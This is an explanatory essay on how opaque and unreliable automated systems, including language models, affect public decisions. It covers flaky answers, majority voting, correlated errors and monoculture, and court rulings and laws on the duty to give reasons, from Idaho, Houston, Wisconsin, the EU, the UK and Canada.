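A model with a 97% chance of being right each time, independently of its other answers, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. The other half came from flakiness, where a model got a question right on some tries and wrong on others.

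The results probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone also missed about 9% of the basic versions. Of the models' wrong answers, 73% came from misreading pictures, which matters more for scanned forms than for typed files. On text-only groups, the top nine models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time.

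Reliability also depended on how much reasoning a model did before answering, which the user can set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 35% of the groups at low effort and for 68% at its highest setting. An agency that chose the cheaper setting might not notice the difference in a short trial, because the model nearly always got at least one of the 16 answers right at either setting.

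### Why voting gives consistency without correctness

An obvious remedy for flakiness is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose it approves a claim with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent. A majority of three approves the claim if all three runs do, or if exactly two do:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.9$, a majority vote of three independent runs gives the more common answer with probability $0.729 + 0.243$, or 97.2%. Using majority votes instead of single runs reduces the chance that two results disagree from 18% to 5.4%.

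| Chance that one run approves | Two runs disagree | A majority of three approves | Two majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 97.2% | 5.4% |
| 70% | 42% | 78.4% | 33.9% |
| 60% | 48% | 64.8% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well when the model already leans strongly one way. It does little for the closest cases, where flakiness is worst.

Majority voting also strengthens the model's leaning, whether or not that leaning is right. If 1,000 claims like the one in the first row all deserve approval, a single run wrongly refuses about 100 of them, and a majority vote of three runs wrongly refuses about 28. If none of them deserves approval, a single run wrongly approves about 900, and voting raises this to about 972. The office would see more stable results in both situations and couldn't tell from the votes which one it was in.

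A system can be perfectly consistent and still useless. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested each gave the same judgement in all 138 insurance scenarios when the question used the plain "yes or no" wording. Two of the three always answered that the policy covered the loss. That matched the majority of people in 61% of scenarios, but there was no sign that the models' answers depended on the facts.

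Votes from several different models are a better safeguard because the models may have different weaknesses, though they also have some in common. In one group of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of their answers, but with the court on only 46% to 54%. The court's ruling isn't a perfect standard in cases that split the judges, but the gap means that agreement among models is weak evidence that a court would reach the same result.

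The votes are more useful if the office records the count as well as the majority answer. With $p = 0.9$, three runs split two to one 27% of the time, and with $p = 0.5$ they split 75% of the time. The office could send every split vote to a caseworker, who would then see a large share of the close cases. She would not see a claim that the model wrongly refused all three times, so the office would also have to check some unanimous results against the original documents.

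## Whether unreliability makes opacity worse

An agency that can't explain its system's results usually defends them by citing the system's accuracy record. If a model has been right in 95% of past cases, a person it refuses has some reason to accept the result, even though nobody can tell her how the model reached it. Unreliability makes opacity worse because it undermines this defence, and the agency rarely has another. When a system with readable rules fails, people can at least look for the fault in those rules.

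How much unreliability worsens the effects of opacity depends on the kind of unreliability. A hidden mistake that always falls on the same people does more damage than inconsistent answers, because a system that keeps changing its answers is easier to expose and someone it wrongly refuses may succeed on a second attempt.

### The argument from accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems by pointing to ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. *Putting explainable AI in context*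 quotes London's conclusion that careful testing matters most where knowledge of causes is this patchy, and that patients suffer when doctors put explanation first.

One objection is that the need for an explanation depends on the kind of decision. *“Just” accuracy* grants that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works, but argues that fairness requires an explanation when a hospital is sharing out scarce resources. Much of public administration also consists of sharing things out. Giving a flat to one family means that another family doesn't get it, while giving one patient aspirin doesn't deprive the next.

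London's argument also supports fewer systems than it may seem to. He wanted regulators to limit each system to tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate, look for conditions in which it fails, and keep checking it in use. His argument would give little support to Australia's aged care formula, since the formula's critics know of no studies comparing its results with how people later fared.

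Fragility weakens the argument because a record describes past conditions. An old drug trial usually still holds, since human bodies change slowly, but a council's applicants, forms and rents can change within months. The housing model, for example, relied on telephone calls until the office replaced its telephone line with a web form. If a points table had given points for calls, any housing officer could have seen on the day of the change that nobody would earn them any more. With a model of 500 decision trees, the office would have to wait up to a year to learn which households registered as homeless, and by then it would have refused another 900 households. But readability only gives people a chance to notice a fault. The government kept using Robodebt's faulty division for nearly three years after the public criticism began.

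Inconsistency weakens the argument in a different way, because an average can hide arbitrary results. Suppose two language models each decide 1,000 claims and get about 950 right. The first has a 5% chance of error on every claim. The second is always right on 900 claims and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 100, so its 95% average overstates those 100 claimants' chances of a correct decision. The office could identify about 50 of them by running all the claims through the second model twice and seeing which results changed.

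Opacity and unreliability can also have a common cause. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that training is highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including their order, so in practice nobody can predict the finished model from the data. If one version of a model rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate version would have accepted, part of the true explanation is an accident of training, which no official could offer as a justification.

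### Four combinations

A reliable system makes few mistakes, even when conditions change, and gives the same answer to the same case. Both readable and opaque systems can have or lack these qualities.

| System | Detecting an error | Correcting it | Contesting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and reliable | The applicant or an adviser can redo the sum | A clerk fixes the record, or the council changes the rule | She points to the wrong entry or the unfair rule |
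| Readable but unreliable | Anyone can compare the rule with real cases, even before launch | Whoever owns the rule can change it for everyone at once | She shows that the rule's assumption is false in her case |
| Opaque but reliable | The agency can follow up outcomes, which give it an error rate but few names | An official with separate evidence can override a result | She can correct her facts, but can't challenge how the model weighed them |
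| Opaque and unreliable | The agency can rerun cases and follow up outcomes, but an applicant can't tell a mistake from a sound refusal | The agency can retrain the model, which may move the errors to other people | She can ask for a human decision, and cite the system's poor record if she can get it |

The combination of opacity and unreliability is the worst, as a simple example shows. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them wrongly if its system is reliable and 200 if it isn't. Suppose also that applicants and advisers find half of the mistakes when they can follow the system's calculation, and none when they can't. Opacity then leaves ten more people wrongly refused with the reliable system and 100 more with the unreliable one, even though the two systems are equally hard to follow.

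The share of errors that readability would uncover is unknown and could be small. People don't always question a rule they understand, and some can correct a wrong fact in their file without understanding the model. But as long as readability uncovers some errors that would otherwise stay hidden, its value grows with the number of errors.

When an opaque system is reliable, the few people it gets wrong are harder to believe. If the system is right 98% of the time, an official who hears a complaint can reasonably assume that the complaint is mistaken, and will usually be correct. Someone with an unusual case then has to convince the official despite the system's good record, without being able to say where it failed. A less reliable system would get more people wrong, but officials would have more reason to believe their complaints.

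### Errors that fall on the same people

An error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose 100,000 people each apply for three benefits they qualify for, and each benefit has its own system that wrongly refuses 5% of them. There will be 15,000 wrong refusals however the errors are spread. If the errors are independent, about 12 people lose all three benefits ($0.05^3 \times 100{,}000 = 12.5$) and roughly 14,300 lose at least one. If a shared fault makes all three systems refuse the same people, 5,000 lose all three benefits and no one else loses any.

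Each system is 95% accurate either way, so auditing each one separately would miss the difference. The difference matters because a household can often get by for a while without one payment, but may be unable to pay the rent if it loses all three.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two systems are wrong about the same case:

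$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two systems' error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. $\rho$ is 0 if the errors are independent and, when the error rates are equal, 1 if the systems always fail together.

The formula matters for an agency that uses one language model to decide claims and another to hear appeals. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read their verdicts from both their internal activity and their text. With one method of reading the internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 on average between models of the same family and 0.26 between those of different families. If the same correlations held for benefit claims, and each model wrongly refused 5% of 100,000 eligible people, the appeals would turn out as follows.

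| Correlation | People wrongly refused twice | Share of the 5,000 first errors that the appeal repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 250 | 5% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 1,485 | 30% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 1,960 | 39% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 5,000 | 100% |

Buying the second model from another company would therefore help, but far less than if the two models' errors were independent. In the experiment it hardly helped: two models of the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for models of different families. With another method of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Accuracy mattered more than family. In the benefits example, reducing both error rates from 5% to 4% within one family would cut the double refusals to about 1,540, nearly as much as switching families would.

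Other studies also find that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

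*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an office that didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which model was right.

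Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because a tempting wrong option misleads people too. Forecasts allow a rough comparison of models with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, one of them the now outdated GPT-4o, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) examined 67 models and found that on multiple-choice questions at least one was nearly always right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same question 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models implied. An official's task is usually closer to writing an answer than to choosing one of four. Still, none of these tests used real benefit claims, so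 the size of the effect in an agency is uncertain.

### The dispute over monoculture

Researchers call wide reliance on one algorithm a monoculture. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single employer or lender who rejects someone on an arbitrary ground, such as the colour of her shoelaces, usually does her no moral wrong. A rule is arbitrary in this sense if it serves the employer's own aims badly, and nobody has a duty to strangers to pursue his own interests efficiently. It becomes wrong when many employers use the same rule, or different rules learned from the same data, and shut her out of much of the job market, because exclusion on that scale needs a justification and an arbitrary rule has none.

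Creel and Hellman limit the first half of this argument to fields where no specific criteria govern the decision, and they treat criminal justice separately because people there have a claim to accurate decisions. Benefits law does set criteria, so even one arbitrary refusal may wrong a claimant who meets them. She also has fewer alternatives than a job applicant, who can try another employer, because there is only one Department for Work and Pensions.

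The proposed remedy is for the decision-maker to keep several models that perform about equally well and choose one at random for each decision, so that no single model's mistake affects every decision about a person. This could help a family that applies for housing every year. Among people who have only one chance, it would only change who loses. An office that adopted it would also have to admit that identical applications can get different results.

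Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture need not exclude more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate who comes second on a shared ranking loses the first job and gets the next. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes come directly from one ranking.

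The reply works for the housing office, which will refuse 900 of its 1,000 applicants under any method. It doesn't work where everyone above a fixed threshold gets the benefit, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. Eligibility for health insurance or a care package typically works this way, so a shared fault can deprive thousands of people without helping anyone else. Using several different systems would give eligible people more chances, but it would also let in more people who don't qualify.

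Evidence from hiring supports parts of both positions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications that one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the company's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers also checked their method on an earlier experiment, in which fictitious applicants had applied to 108 large American firms that didn't share a single screening system. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of jobs also differed in other ways. Government employers also use such vendors, and by 2023 eight of the ten largest US federal agencies were using algorithms from another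 one, HireVue.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, around 20% got none, although some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job. But when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked more if every firm used the same model, because people at the top of a shared ranking receive many offers and can choose between them.

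Monoculture may also lower the quality of decisions overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and conditions stay the same. In their model, two employers, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer. A human assessor ranks them correctly 80% of the time and otherwise puts the best candidate last. An algorithm makes that mistake 6% of the time.

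If both employers use the algorithm, they hire the two best candidates 94% of the time. If each relies on its own assessor, they miss the best candidate only when both assessors err, which happens 4% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.2$), so they hire the two best 96% of the time. But each employer does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and are worse off than if neither had.

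The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. With a 3% error rate, it would beat the two assessors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the possible loss in a different hiring model and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is mainly a warning to agencies that replace many separate judgements with one system only slightly better than each.

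### Testing from outside

An auditor with access to a system can test it without understanding how it works. The auditor can submit the same case 50 times and tally the answers, or change one fact and see whether the result changes. Opacity therefore does little to hide unreliability. Unreliability is harder to measure in a human official, who may remember the file when given it again.

Testers can also examine automated systems on a scale that would be impossible with human officials. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, which produced 464,805 results. An official who took ten minutes over each would need about 45 years. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. But because the models' decisions were correlated, applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected for all of them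 below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

Testing allows people to scrutinize an opaque system, but even a large test can miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers from pymetrics had pooled all the job applications and found no racial disparity that would concern American regulators. In the pooled data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the regulators' usual warning level of 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that 10.6% of positions fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

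They could do this because pymetrics gave them data and ran its models for them. A claimant and her adviser normally have no such access. The agency that refused her may not have it either if a supplier controls the model and has since replaced the version used to decide her case.

Rerunning cases also can't detect an error that a system makes every time. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these errors by asking models about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, and the tester can be certain of this without knowing which statement is true. A benefits office could do the same with "her savings are above the limit" and "her savings are not above the limit".

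But models that accept the false statement and reject the true one don't contradict themselves, so their answers look the same as correct ones. Checking for contradictions caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their text answers, depending on the dataset. To find the rest, someone has to check another source, such as the claimant's bank statement. Outside testing can therefore make up for much of what an agency doesn't understand about inconsistent answers, but less of what it doesn't understand about consistent mistakes.

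### Inconsistent judges

Human decisions are often opaque and inconsistent too, and American asylum cases provide some of the best evidence. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag concluded in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that the outcome of a claim apparently depended largely on which official decided it. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* reports that the variation was especially striking between judges in adjacent courtrooms of the same court, even after the researchers allowed for applicants' nationality. In the same research, female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37% (Pickens, 2019, *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*).

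The gaps have not closed. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that analyses immigration records, found that one judge in the San Francisco court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8% over the six years up to August 2025. Comparisons between courts can mislead, because applicants' nationalities and circumstances vary. Within one court, TRAC argues in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, random assignment should give every judge who hears enough cases a similar mix, so the merits of the cases can't explain a large gap. If the San Francisco court assigned cases at random, this inconsistency is far larger than most that researchers have measured in language models.

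Anyone who rejects an automated system because it sometimes gives two answers to the same case should therefore check how often two officials would disagree on it. But the comparison doesn't excuse the system, because an asylum seeker gains nothing from learning that an inconsistent model is no worse than inconsistent judges. Researchers could discover how much outcomes depend on the judge only because the records link each decision to a judge. To allow the same scrutiny of a model, an agency would have to record which version and prompt produced each result, and let outsiders compare the results.

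Greater consistency does not mean greater accuracy either. The Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026) reported from TRAC's data that judges denied 94% of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026, compared with 50% in June 2024. When judges grant only about 6% of claims, two typical judges can disagree about no more than 12% of them. At 50%, they could have disagreed about every claim. Judges now have much less room to differ, whether or not the new denials are right.

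A model trained on these judges' past decisions could give every applicant the same answer each time, which would improve on the lottery, but its accuracy would be much harder to establish. A hospital can find out whether a patient recovered, but immigration courts have no reliable record of which applicants would have faced persecution at home, so a test could show only how often the model agreed with the judges. London's defence depends on a measure of success that doesn't come from the decision-makers, and nobody has such a measure for asylum.

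## Legal duties to give reasons

When nobody can measure whether a decision was right, as with asylum, a court can examine little except the reasons for it. Suppose an office stops a woman's housing benefit and writes that she has lived with a partner since March. She can reply that the man is her brother, and a court can consider whether the law allows the office to stop the benefit because she lives with a partner. The official also has to look for evidence about the man before giving this reason, which may prevent the mistake. If the office writes only that she "no longer meets the criteria", the letter contains no specific reason for her to dispute or the court to review.

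Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, notes that appeal judges look for errors in the law or in its application to the facts, and that a failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. He thinks the law can already deal with opacity caused by secrecy or complexity, because a judge can order a company to disclose a secret and can ask an expert to explain something complicated. Where even experts cannot explain a machine learning system, he suggests that the law may need a new form of explanation, or may have to keep machines out of some decisions.

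The best-known American cases concern secrecy and depend on due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Property here includes a disabled person's existing benefits and a teacher's secure job.

### Idaho: why a budget fell

Idaho pays for support that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live in the community instead of an institution. Each year an assessor interviews the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and software calculates a budget from the assessor's entries. When the state cut people's budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants.

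The formula turned out to be a list of dollar amounts to add or subtract according to a person's circumstances and needs. For one woman it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs. Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but the dollar amounts came from very poor data. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) reports that the department started with 3,512 records and used 733. One faulty record listed a participant's budget as $24 million.

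The department's staff estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants, but nobody had checked the actual number. Staff had previously reconsidered some budgets by hand and raised 62% of those, but the state had abolished that step. The department pointed out in its defence that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that this could be true while hundreds of people still had too little.

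Winmill decided what procedures were due by weighing how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce mistakes and how far a better one would reduce them, and what the better one would cost the government. He ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits.

Winmill also rejected the letter that the department proposed to send when a budget fell. It had one box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. Suppose a man's budget fell because the assessor now thought he could dress himself. If she had watched him do it, the ticked box and a note about dressing would tell him enough to argue back. But if she had relied on somebody else's remark, she could tick the same box without mentioning the remark, and he wouldn't know to dispute it. He wanted separate boxes for "observed" and "verified",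 with a space for the assessor to explain how she had verified the change.

The appeals had similar gaps. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and people who lost this first review weren't told why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian. A coordinator who helped participants arrange their services testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone and most couldn't read the notice.

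Winmill gave the department 90 days to submit four plans. The department had to let participants use the assessment questions and scores in appeals, find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut, define "health and safety", and improve the tool and test it regularly. Only part of the order concerned disclosure, because even a clear letter would have been little use to someone who couldn't read it.

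### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their pupils' test results with average growth across Texas. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret even from the district.

SAS divided each score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, and teachers whose result was below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. If a teacher's pupils gained three points less than average and the standard error was 1.4, the result was −2.14, which put the teacher in the lowest category. With a standard error of 1.6, the result was −1.88, which put the teacher in a higher category. The district aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

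Nine teachers and their union sued the district. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) records that the district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. The district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from this information. The teachers' expert witness couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code. The district didn't audit the scores. It also wouldn't promptly correct a mistake, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost extra and might change other teachers' scores.

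Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had described its methods to them, but their urine samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that a description was not enough and that the controllers should have had a chance to test the samples themselves. Smith decided that the teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, and wrote that if the district couldn't use secret scores fairly, the remedy was to overturn its policy.

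The ruling was preliminary and only let the claim about secrecy go to trial. Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly for their use to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A teacher could therefore object that SAS might have miscalculated her score, but she couldn't stop the district from using a correctly calculated score that measured teaching badly.

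The case ended in a settlement in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reproduced in *Good news VAM is dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers added that this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

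In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis had much more to lose and learned less about his score. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included three scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, all high on a scale of one to ten. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by supervision.

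In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the company that makes COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighed the facts. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the sentencing court didn't know the method either. But the justices thought Loomis had enough information to challenge his scores, because he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

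That reply does not answer his objection, as the dispute about gender shows. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a sign of risk. The state believed COMPAS scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its view because the method was secret. The court still held that using gender made the scores more accurate, without establishing how COMPAS used it.

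The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Every report that contains the scores must carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful but can't work out from them how much to discount a score of eight out of ten.

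The three systems hid different things:

| | Idaho budgets | Houston teachers | Loomis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person check the facts used? | Yes, but not copy the assessment questions or use them at a hearing | Only a few of them | Yes, the answers about his record |
| Could the person check the calculation? | Yes, once the state had to disclose it | No | No |
| What did the result do? | It set the limit on spending | It was a ground for dismissal | It was one factor, according to the court |
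| Who won? | The participants | The teachers, on secrecy only | The state |

Loomis lost mainly because the Wisconsin court believed that his risk scores had carried "little or no weight". The court relied on the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence anyway. The Houston school district's lawyers similarly argued that the score was just one factor a hearing officer might consider. Judge Smith said it "beggars belief" that an officer could ignore the number that the district itself used to define a bad teacher. He looked at the district's targets and dismissal policy, which are better evidence than the sentencing judge's statement because people are bad at identifying what influenced them.

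None of these rulings settles what the law requires of a model that is public but too complicated to follow. If the housing office published its model's 500 trees, a refused applicant could hire someone to run her file through them and confirm that 0.41 was the right score. Publishing them would probably meet the Houston standard, but it would not meet the Idaho one, because she still couldn't tell what had lowered her score and so couldn't prepare an answer.

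### The European Union and the UK

Rights under European law also depend on how much a score counts in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if the person consents, if a contract requires them, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

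The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A company that supplies risk scores to a public body could therefore owe an explanation to the person it scored, even though an official issues the decision. How strongly officials rely on a score is a question of fact, and useful evidence would include how often they override it and how long they spend on each case.

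In 2025 the same court decided what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The court said that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

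Publishing the code of the 500 trees would fail this standard, because the European court wanted an ordinary person to understand the result well enough to challenge it. The Houston teachers, however, would have been glad to have the code. Smith wanted them to be able to catch a miscalculation, and for that they needed the actual method and data.

The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's, case by case. National law can't require that trade secrets always prevail. Loomis got no such procedure. With one, a Wisconsin judge could at least have found out how COMPAS used gender.

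Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision that an organisation based on output from certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation. These systems include many used for public benefits, policing and migration. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when an official is involved, so the decision need not be solely automated. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, and the amended text may give a different date.

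Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, replaces the UK's version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Organisations may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matter a great deal in disability benefit claims.

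### Canada's published assessment

Canada requires federal bodies to assess an automated system before they use it. Its immigration department uses one to sort temporary visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how staff handle each file. The department has published its Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the system and a review by the National Research Council.

The assessment is a questionnaire in which many questions take a yes-or-no answer or a rating. Officials say, for example, whether the system affects people's rights or access to services, and whether people can challenge the outcome. The answers earn weighted points, and the total puts the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. A harm that none of the questions cover adds nothing to the total, which is a common weakness of scoring systems.

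*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. The documents emphasise transparency and procedural safeguards, while the applicants tried to work out how officials had decided by comparing their cases with other people's. Their theories may well have been wrong, since someone who sees that two refused applicants had both changed jobs can't tell whether that affected the decisions.

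Das and colleagues found two more mismatches. The documents present one procedure for everybody, but applicants' experiences depended on how suspiciously travel by people of their nationality is treated. The assessment also didn't adequately capture the harm of waiting, which applicants experienced as serious in itself because it disrupted their families and plans.

Reddit users are a biased sample because people whose visas arrive promptly have little reason to post. Some of those who did post may never have heard of the assessment. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing the documents did not meet applicants' need for an explanation, but weaker evidence about whether the documents would help someone who read them. To test that, researchers could give the assessment to 100 refused applicants and ask each what they would say in an appeal.

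An impact assessment describes a system, so it probably wouldn't tell most refused applicants why their own applications failed. Lawyers have also complained about the refusal letters sent by Canada's immigration department. Since 2018 its officers have used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses files so that they can decide faster. Critics say the resulting refusals rely on standard templates with little connection to the applicant's evidence. The department says Chinook isn't AI and doesn't make decisions. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help applicants whose letters ignore evidence they sent, such as bank statements.

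The assessment is more useful to people who monitor the department. It gives journalists and members of parliament an official account that they can hold the government to, and it gave Das and colleagues material to study. British MPs learned little from ministers about how software selects benefit claims, and even a routine questionnaire would have helped them.

### The case for secrecy

The publisher of Idaho's assessment booklet wanted to keep it out of appeal hearings because it expected to lose money if people copied the booklet, and feared that families who knew the questions would rehearse their answers. Protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming are the usual arguments against disclosure.

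Winmill thought narrower measures would meet both concerns. A court order could forbid people from sharing the material, and participants would usually need only the scoring pages. He gave more weight to the risk of mistakes. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behaviour that wins someone a result they don't deserve. By this definition, a man who invents seizures is gaming the system, but a disabled man who learns that he should mention his real seizures isn't, because he makes the result more accurate. Publication would help both of them, although Idaho's assessors also look at medical records, which would make it fairly hard to sustain a false claim.

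The argument for secrecy is strongest for fraud detection. If a benefits agency announced that it checks everyone who reports a new address and a new bank account in the same week, organised fraudsters would report them in different weeks. Honest claimants would be unlikely to use the information to avoid a check, since they don't plan house moves around it. The agency could still tell a claimant after a check why it had picked her, although fraudsters could learn something from many such letters.

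Gaming a score wastes effort and can make it less informative, and disclosing a trade secret may discourage a company from developing new products. But Cofone and Strandburg also cite research in which making an algorithm transparent improved its predictions, in some cases even when people could game it easily. Disclosure may also let competitors build a better product, which would benefit the public, if not the supplier.

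A disclosure requirement caused a setback in Idaho. After the 2016 ruling, the department agreed to replace its tool and chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. The participants' lawyers later asked for the user's manual, and the publisher refused. In September 2023 a judge ruled that the state had to either disclose the manual to participants who asked for it in budget appeals or find another supplier (Lutz 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

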